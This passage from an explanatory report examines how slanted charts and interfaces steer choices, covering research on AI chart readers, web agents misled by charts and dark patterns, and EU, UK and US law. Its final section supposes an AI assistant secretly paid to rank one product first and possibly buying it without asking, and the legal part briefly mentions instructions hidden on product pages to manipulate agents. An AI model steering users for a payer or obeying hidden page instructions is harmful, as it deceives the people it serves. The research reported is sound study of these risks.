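If 60% of participants choose C when shown the accuracy bars and 50% do when shown the error bars, the swap test can't show which chart is slanted. To find out, the testers can stipulate the values, as described at the start. They could tell half the participants that an error costs $10 and the other half that it costs $40. At $45 an hour, C is $180 a year cheaper than B at the lower error cost, and B is $180 a year cheaper than C at the higher one. If the people told $40 wrongly choose C more often than the people told $10 wrongly choose B, the page favours C.

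Assigning values also lets testers detect shifts that cancel out. A new format might move some people from B to C and just as many from C to B, leaving the overall shares unchanged. The testers would still see whether more people were choosing the wrong option for their assigned values. They also need the version with free choices to see whether the page changes how bad people think an error would be.

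AI-generated pages need a further step, because an assistant may produce a different page each time it gets the same request. Testers could generate a hundred pages from one request and show each to a few people. They can also check the assistant's recommendations without recruiting anyone. If it recommends C, they can swap the names and positions of B and C and ask again. An assistant that still picks the first option in the list, as some small models did with hotel rooms, isn't comparing the figures.

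### Why simulated users can't replace people

Having language models play the participants would be much cheaper. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can do this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, had them read three online comments on each topic, and asked for their views again. Six language models simulated each person, using details such as age, education and personality.

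When the models were given a person's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall bias towards agreement or disagreement. But individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. All six predicted more frequent but smaller changes of view than people actually made, and their rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to people's rankings. When the models also had to predict the starting views, none of the six matched people's final views.

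Simulated participants' reactions to wording are especially relevant to a swap test. Pohl and colleagues showed half the real participants a statement supporting each proposal and half a statement opposing it. After participants read the comments about basic income, support fell by similar amounts with either wording (0.43 and 0.36 points). In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, support fell by 0.54 points with the supportive wording and by only 0.05 with the opposing one. A researcher relying on that model would have reported a presentation effect that the real participants didn't show.

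The study measured opinions rather than choices between products, and models might do better with a simple table of prices. But Pilli and Nallur also had mixed results when they used models to predict people's choices. Simulated users may help testers find a confusing question before the experiment begins, but testers still need to recruit people to learn whether accuracy bars steer managers towards C.

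## Which safeguards help people facing a slanted presentation?

Few pages that present options will go through a swap test, so readers need some protection from slants that nobody has caught. The table shows whether each safeguard helps readers notice the slant, understand the facts or make a better choice. A dash marks a gap in the evidence.

| Safeguard | Noticing | Understanding | Choice | Cost, measured or likely |
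|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming a sponsor or an AI author | Better with sponsor labels | – | No clear protection | Fewer car sales in one experiment |
| Warning | – | Differences look less exaggerated | – | A few seconds of reading |
| Training in charts | Better in one teaching experiment | – | – | Lesson time |
| Underlying figures | – | People read values correctly | Better when the page adds up the costs | More to read |
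| Second display or added context | Better with simple comparison lines | Better | – | A more crowded page |
| Stating priorities first | – | – | – | Time and effort |
| Checking by an AI system | Unreliable | – | – | False reassurance |
| Watching over an AI agent | Slightly worse | – | Better | Attention and control |

### Labels on AI-written summaries

Labels in the book experiment helped people detect the promotion, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. An "AI-generated" label gives readers less information, because it shows that AI wrote the text but not whether anyone paid for it.

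Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, report a field experiment with such labels on a large Asian website that sells cars at an average price of about $62,000. From November 2024 to August 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven versions of the product page, about 22,000 to each. One version had no summary of customer reviews. The other six had a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, and that was labelled "AI-Generated", labelled "Human Editor-Generated" or unlabelled.

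| Summary on the page | Appointment requests per 100 cars viewed | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, human label | 2.41 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70 | 85 |
| Strengths only, human label | 2.70 | 110 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.47 | 87 |

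When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label raised requests for a dealer appointment by 18% compared with no label, but cut purchases per person by 48%. Both effects were statistically significant in a model that controlled for price, brand, ratings and earlier browsing (the coefficients, which are not percentages, were 0.089 for appointments and −0.204 for purchases).

Choi and colleagues think shoppers assume that an AI system has read many reviews, so the label makes the whole summary more believable. Believable strengths make a car seem worth a trip to the dealer, but once people are about to spend $62,000, the believable weaknesses matter more because people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews and higher ratings, which supports this explanation.

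The explanation only partly fits the results for strengths-only summaries. As expected, the label didn't reduce purchases when the summary contained no weaknesses. But the label should also have made the strengths more persuasive, and people instead requested fewer appointments with it than without it. The experiment tracked clicks and sales, so we can only guess what shoppers believed about the label.

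Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, doubts that the effect is general, because it shows up in only a couple of the seven groups. He also warns that so many comparisons can produce chance findings. The two main coefficients are 4.9 and 3.4 times their standard errors, so they remain statistically significant after a simple correction for ten comparisons. But Holtz asks whether the standard errors should account for many shoppers looking at the same cars, and the fall in purchases is based on only 108 sales. (Holtz, of Columbia Business School, disclosed a paid part-time position at OpenAI.)

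The label backfired for the website, which lost sales, but it may have helped some shoppers. A person who takes high running costs seriously and keeps her $62,000 could well have chosen wisely, though sales figures can't show which shoppers did. An AI label also doesn't help with omissions. It might make C's extra errors more believable to the office manager if the summary mentions them, but she can't tell from the label that they are missing.

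### Warnings and training

A warning can point out a specific distortion before people see it. Reading an explanation of shortened axes just beforehand reduced their effect on people but did not eliminate it. Later warnings face more obstacles. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (Nadib, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people kept relying on a false claim after reading a clear correction. Corrections also tend to spread more slowly than false claims, and they only work on readers who trust them.

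Another weakness of general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" is that people can doubt an AI system without checking its output. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of charts asked ChatGPT to make some, and the results had an average of 2.4 design flaws. Participants reported high trust and rarely verified anything, although one said that ChatGPT can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". They tended to react only after something had visibly gone wrong, and a slanted chart usually looks fine. A warning such as "Check where the axis starts" is probably more useful because it gives the reader something specific to do.

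There is little research on teaching people to resist misleading charts. According to the review *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025), few teaching experiments focus only on reading and interpreting charts. In one that aimed to help students identify deceptive charts, the students learned most from making charts themselves. Perhaps having to choose an axis range makes people more likely to notice the range someone else chose. Training has limits, though, since the PhD students from quantitative fields in the shortened-axis experiments were also misled.

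### The underlying figures and a second display

Giving people the figures behind a chart helps them read it correctly, but a shortened axis can still exaggerate their impression of the difference, as it did in Correll's experiment. Figures seem to help more when they are exactly what the reader needs to know, as in the insurance calculator, which printed each plan's yearly cost.

Another approach is to add context to the chart. A line chart of one company's share price can be accurate and still mislead if somebody picked that company because it did unusually well. Nadib and colleagues tested whether five extra lines for comparison would help. In a preregistered experiment, 500 people saw persuasive charts about share prices or COVID-19. The researchers chose the extra lines in one of five ways:

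- *Percentiles.* The lines mark the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of all the data.
- *Real examples near those percentiles.* Each line is an actual company or country.
- *Typical examples.* Software groups the data by shape and picks one line from each group.
- *Similar cases.* A language model suggests comparable companies or countries. The researchers asked it ten times and kept those that appeared at least seven times.
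- *Random cases.*

People who saw the extra lines judged more accurately how the company or country ranked among the rest. They also trusted the chart more and thought its context was more complete. The first three methods worked best for accuracy, and similar cases worked best for trust. Even random lines helped, so they could be an option when designers can't agree on a fair comparison. In earlier experiments by the same group, simple grey lines helped people notice selectively picked data, but more complicated statistical displays did not.

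The experiment measured judgements about charts, so it is unclear whether anyone would have invested differently. More lines also make a chart harder to read, so the researchers stopped at five.

For the office manager, a useful second display would change the units and the comparison. Suppose the supplier's page shows her this table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms per hour | 10 | 15 | 30 |
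| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Added cost per year | $0 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

C doubles B's speed and loses a single point of accuracy, which sounds like a good deal. She could then ask what each step up adds over a year:

| | From A to B | From B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 40 | 40 |
| Added cost | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Added errors | 0 | 12 |

The two steps now look the same except for the errors. If B is worth buying, the choice to go on to C depends on what an error costs. At $45 an hour, C breaks even when an error costs $25, as before.

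The second table isn't neutral either, because it makes the errors hard to miss. It is useful because the manager can compare it with the first. If she would choose the same option from both tables, the format probably isn't determining her choice. If she would switch, she knows which figure to put a price on before she decides. A pie chart of the same accuracy figures would help her much less, because it would keep the supplier's choice of what to measure.

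This is still a proposal because the experiments on added context didn't test choices like hers. The manager may also stay attached to whichever option looked best at first. But a similar remedy worked on language models, whose advice became much more consistent when the question stated the chances of both success and failure.

### Deciding what matters before seeing the options

No trial seems to have directly tested asking people to state their priorities first. Doing so might help, because a red "36 errors a year" can't influence a value the manager wrote down before she opened the page. But she may not know what an error costs, and a number she invents to fill in a box deserves little weight.

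She can avoid this problem by writing down ranges. Suppose she is confident that an hour is worth between $40 and $50 and that an error costs at least $45. By the earlier formulas, B beats A when an hour is worth more than $37.50, and C beats B only when it is worth more than $37.50 + 0.3 × the cost of an error, which is at least $51. B is therefore the best option throughout her ranges. If the ranges had left two options open, she would know which estimate to improve.

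Whoever asks the questions can slant them, as in the simulated headphone sales, where the assistant never asked about the feature that mattered most. The manager is safer if she writes her list before talking to the assistant and includes every cost she can think of.

### Can an AI system catch the slant?

A reader who doubts a chart can ask an AI system to check it. *MisVisFix* (2025) describes a dashboard that uses language models to detect, explain and correct misleading charts. However, the same tricks that mislead people can also mislead AI systems that read charts.

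*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair used the same data, but one had a misleading design. The models answered the same question about each chart on a seven-point scale, with no hint that anything might be wrong. In more than 16,000 responses, inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing the chart affected nine models, and shortened axes affected seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with inverted axes, recognising them in 79 of 100 charts.

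A changed answer could be a better one, so a follow-up measured errors. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, define a *deception score*:

deception score = average of (error on the misleading chart − error on the ordinary chart)

If the right answer is 3 and a model answers 4 for the ordinary chart and 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, and the pair adds 2 to the total. The researchers then tried a remedy in which the model first wrote out the chart's data and the properties of its axes, then answered the question using both this description and the image.

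| Model | Score from the chart alone | Score with the data written out first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

The extra step reduced the score for eight of the ten models and raised it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen model. In some failures the model wrote down the wrong values, and in others it correctly noted an inverted axis but did not account for it in its answer. Large errors also remained. GPT-4o's score for inverted axes fell from 1.97 to 1.35, so these charts still shifted its answers by more than a point.

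Models may also overlook a misleading design when nobody asks about it. In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda (2026) asked a GPT-5.2 agent to rate the appearance and readability of ten flawed charts. The agent gave one chart the top mark on all five measures of appearance and rated several others as very readable. This was a tiny test, with one pass per chart and no accurate charts for comparison. A misleading chart can also be attractive and easy to read, so high ratings on these measures are not necessarily wrong. But a designer who asks an AI system "Is this chart clear?" could take a good rating as approval. Panda recommends asking explicitly about axes and proportions.

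These mistakes matter more when the system acts on what it reads. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as *web agents*, which use websites on a person's behalf. Each agent read a dashboard, chose an action such as sending a region for priority review, and submitted a form. There were 140 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differed only in whether the chart was misleading.

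The agents completed 77.4% of the tasks with ordinary charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. The best result with misleading charts was 54.3%, for Claude Opus 4.8. When an agent succeeded with the ordinary chart and failed with the misleading one, it took the action the distortion suggested 89% of the time. The misleading charts were therefore pushing agents towards a particular wrong action, not simply confusing them.

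A general warning about misleading charts raised success from 40.8% to 45.6% among the six models that received it. GPT-5.5 improved substantially, but several models barely changed or got worse. Detailed instructions for verifying charts helped even less for an agent running on GPT-5.4. It completed 60 of the 140 misleading tasks with the instructions and 57 without them, because it gained 20 tasks but failed 17 that it had completed without the instructions.

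An AI helper can make people more confident whether or not it is right. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looking at charts about how an AI system makes decisions felt that they understood more, and trusted the system more, when a language model's explanation accompanied the chart. The Dutch study of breast cancer information showed that people can feel informed without being informed. A loss of trust isn't always harmful, either. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who better understood charts explaining biased AI models trusted the models less, apparently because they could see the bias.

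### People watching over an agent

If the manager lets an AI agent shop for her, the agent will also encounter the preselected boxes and hidden terms that catch people. Studies disagree about how well agents cope with these designs. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), deceptive designs worked on people in 31% to 33% of tasks and on agents in more than 70%, and they worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned more. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of the designs, and five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, but the agents' results differed. Differences in the agents and websites tested may both have contributed.

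Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether human oversight helps. They built 16 websites with one deceptive design each. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

| Deceptive design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people watching the agent |
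|---|---|---|
| Harmful preselected setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced sharing of data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average for all 16 designs | 72% | 85% |

Tang and colleagues' figures show that oversight helped in ten of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four and led to worse results in two, although their text says it helped in 14. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for individual designs are rough.

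The agent may account for part of the improvement. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the ones in the table. For those five, average avoidance still rose from 33% to 54%, so being asked may have made people more careful. But people also avoided designs by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them but left the purchase unfinished.

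Watching an AI agent work didn't make people more observant. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when watching, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice. Many looked only at the option the agent had selected. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

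The agents weren't much better at recognising manipulation. None of the six that Tang and colleagues tested explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 designs. They often avoided the manipulation by luck, for instance by picking the first reasonably priced item and ignoring the sales pitch around the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified a preselected box for sharing information but left it ticked because unticking it wasn't part of the task.

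Participants were happy to let an agent fill in forms or search through settings, but most wanted to make the important decisions themselves. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices and wait. The office has only three options, so the manager would see A and B again before she approved C.

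## What does the law forbid and require?

The safeguards in the previous section mostly rely on the reader. The law can put duties on the company that presents the options. In the EU, the UK and the US, a company can break the rules even if every statement on its page is true. The rules differ in whom they protect and in how much harm a slanted presentation has to do before they apply.

### True statements that mislead

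The EU's main law on this is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the directive contains a general ban on unfair practices, rules on misleading actions and omissions, limits on aggressive practices, and a blacklist of practices that are always illegal.

Under Article 6, a seller misleads people if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct" and to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise make. Article 7 covers leaving out or hiding information the consumer needs. A page that praises C's speed in large type and gives its error rate in pale grey could break either article.

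In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains that this is not a statistical test, so a regulator needn't prove that a page misled some percentage of readers. The guidelines also cite *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. Experiments on framing or shortened axes could therefore serve as evidence.

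A 2019 amendment added rules on ranking, which it defines as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology is used. A company that lets consumers search among different sellers' products must explain the main factors that determine the order of the results. The blacklist of banned practices now includes showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher position. A regulator doesn't have to show that a blacklisted practice changed anyone's choice.

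### When does the AI Act's ban apply?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The original draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament had it widened. The final version has four conditions:

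1. *Supply or use.* A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. *Technique.* The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. *Distorted behaviour.* The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
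4. *Significant harm.* The decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

All four must hold, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm.

A slanted comparison could meet the first three. The Commission explains that making an informed decision requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each. A reader lacks that knowledge if the assistant leaves out B. The Commission also lists misdirection as an example of a subliminal technique, where a system draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. Manipulation can count even if nobody intends it, since an AI system can learn it from training data. But incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

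Most ordinary slants probably won't meet the fourth condition. In the earlier example, a slanted page cost 500 managers only $300 a year each. The European Commission considers how many people are affected, along with the severity, duration and reversibility of the harm and the vulnerability of those harmed, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. Adding up many small losses therefore seems unlikely to meet the condition.

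The same technique could meet the condition if more were at stake. The guidelines' examples include a chatbot that sells fraudulent products and a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance, though the second falls under a separate ban on exploiting vulnerable groups. A health assistant that hid a treatment's death rate could plausibly cause equally serious harm.

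The Commission wants a narrow reading because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission also excludes lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate and relevant information. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that common and lawful practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so judges could set different limits.

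Unlike Article 5, consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so a comparison that costs each buyer $300 can be illegal under the Directive even if it is legal under Article 5.

### Deceptive interfaces on platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). It also allows the Commission to issue guidelines on practices such as giving some choices more prominence than others.

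This ban on steering is narrower than it sounds, because it excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection regulation already covers. If a marketplace steers a consumer towards C, the Directive will usually apply instead. The boundary is hard to draw because the Directive is so broad that lawyers can't easily say which practices fall outside it.

The law may also apply to settings that have nothing to do with a purchase. In April 2025, a German civil rights group alleged in a complaint that Meta had made its non-algorithmic feed hard to find and prevented users from making it the default (GFF, 2025). In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark misled people about which accounts it had verified.

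### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Directive with the Digital Fairness Act. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the proposal keeps the existing definitions of misleading and aggressive practices and adds an explicit ban on dark patterns. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state.

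None of this is law yet. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council may still amend the text, and there is no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force.

The new blacklist would include ten dark patterns, one of which is preselecting an option that the buyer has to reject. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* lists two others: presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. A page with a large "Upgrade to C" button and no visible way to keep A could fall under the last of these, but just printing C in a brighter colour probably wouldn't.

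The proposal also covers AI agents that can buy things. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a maximum price) or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even from consumers who chose full autonomy.

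Lawyers already disagree about how far this rule extends. It is unclear whether a commission that the seller pays only after a sale counts as payment "for proposing" the contract. A shop also has an obvious interest in selling its own products, so on one reading its assistant could never buy from the shop's catalogue without asking. The ban on dark patterns concerns interfaces that manipulate consumers and doesn't mention sellers who manipulate the agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a product page.

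### The UK and the United States

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, resembles the EU Directive. Under the Act, a trader commits a misleading omission by leaving out information the average consumer needs for an informed decision, by giving it unclearly or too late, or by hiding a commercial purpose that isn't obvious from the context. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

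The authority had already applied an older version of these rules to ranking. In 2019 it secured commitments from six hotel booking sites, including Expedia and Booking.com, to tell users when the commission a hotel pays has affected its position in the search results.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Its 1983 policy statement on deception sets three tests:

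1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The FTC judges it from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices or conduct regarding the product.

The FTC only has to show that a company misled a significant minority of reasonable consumers. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

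In 2022 the FTC used this standard against Credit Karma, a website that recommends credit cards and loans. According to the complaint, the site told people they were "pre-approved" for offers, but for many of these offers, lenders rejected almost a third of applicants. The company had tested versions of its interface and found that people clicked more often on "pre-approved" than on a message that their odds were "excellent". Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million and to stop making such claims. A company that tests many descriptions and keeps the one that sells best may therefore be creating evidence against itself, although "pre-approved" was further from the truth than "three times as fast" is for C.

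### Rules that prescribe the format

Under a ban on misleading designs, the company still designs the page, and a regulator may have to prove later that the page misled people. Regulators can instead decide in advance what people will see. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did this for mortgages with the Loan Estimate, a three-page form that lenders have had to use for most home loans since October 2015.

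The form puts the interest rate, monthly payment and closing costs in the same places for every lender. A section for comparing loans shows how much the borrower will have paid after five years and how much of the debt those payments will have cleared, so a lender can't pick the period that makes its loan look cheapest, as the supplier could when it compared the costs of renting and buying C.

The Bureau tested drafts in interviews before comparing the new forms with the old ones on 858 people. Those who used the new forms were on average 29% better at answering questions about the loans. This is good evidence that people understood the new forms better, but the test didn't measure whether they chose better loans.

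A fixed format is easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether the lender used the form and filled it in correctly. But it works best for products whose important features are known in advance. It also locks in the regulator's choices, such as the Loan Estimate's five-year horizon, which is a poor fit for a borrower who will move in two years. The Loan Estimate also arrives only after a person has applied, when an advertisement or an assistant may already have steered her to that lender.

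### An assistant that takes money from C's seller

Suppose an AI assistant ranks C first and states only true facts, but C's seller pays the company that runs the assistant. Which laws apply depends first on who is asking. The office manager is buying for work, so she isn't a consumer, and neither the Directive nor the proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect her. She would have to rely on national law or on narrower EU rules against misleading advertising to businesses. Article 25 might help her if the assistant is part of an online marketplace, because the article also protects a platform's business users. In the United States, the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers.

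Someone who buys C for her own household paperwork has more protection. The table gives the likely results under EU consumer law.

| What the assistant did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Hid a payment for the top position | Illegal, whether or not it changed her choice |
| Disclosed the payment but left out C's extra cost and errors | Probably a misleading omission |
| Disclosed the payment and gave the full figures | Probably legal |
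| Did the same, then bought C without asking | Not illegal for that reason alone now, but illegal under the proposal |

The first row depends on what the money was for. A flat fee that every seller pays to appear in the list wouldn't count as payment for a higher position, but a larger commission that moves C up would. A court would also have to accept that asking a chatbot for a recommendation is an online search. The broad definition of ranking suggests that it is.

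In the second row, the question is whether the average consumer needs the missing figures and would probably decide differently with them. An extra $1,500 a year is hard to call unimportant. The importance of 12 more errors depends on their consequences, so the seller would argue that they matter little for household paperwork.

The third row relies heavily on disclosure, although labels did not clearly protect buyers in the book experiment. The fourth row applies only to an assistant that can conclude contracts. The proposed rules on agents would not cover an assistant that only recommends C, but the general rules on misleading practices still would.

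Under American law, the assistant's claims about itself would matter more. In 2020 the FTC accused LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, of selling positions in rankings it described as objective. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. If C's assistant calls its advice independent, that statement is false, even if its figures are accurate. If it says nothing about its independence, the FTC would have to argue that a reasonable person expects impartial advice and that the hidden payment was material.

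The AI Act's ban would probably not apply in any of these versions, because a loss of a few hundred dollars a year is unlikely to count as significant harm.

To prove the case, investigators would need to know whether the payment changed the ranking, and they can't learn that from a single conversation. They could give the assistant the same requests with the payment removed from its instructions and see whether C still came first. Under Article 34 of the proposed Act, courts and authorities could order a company to disclose how an online practice works, which might give investigators the access they need.
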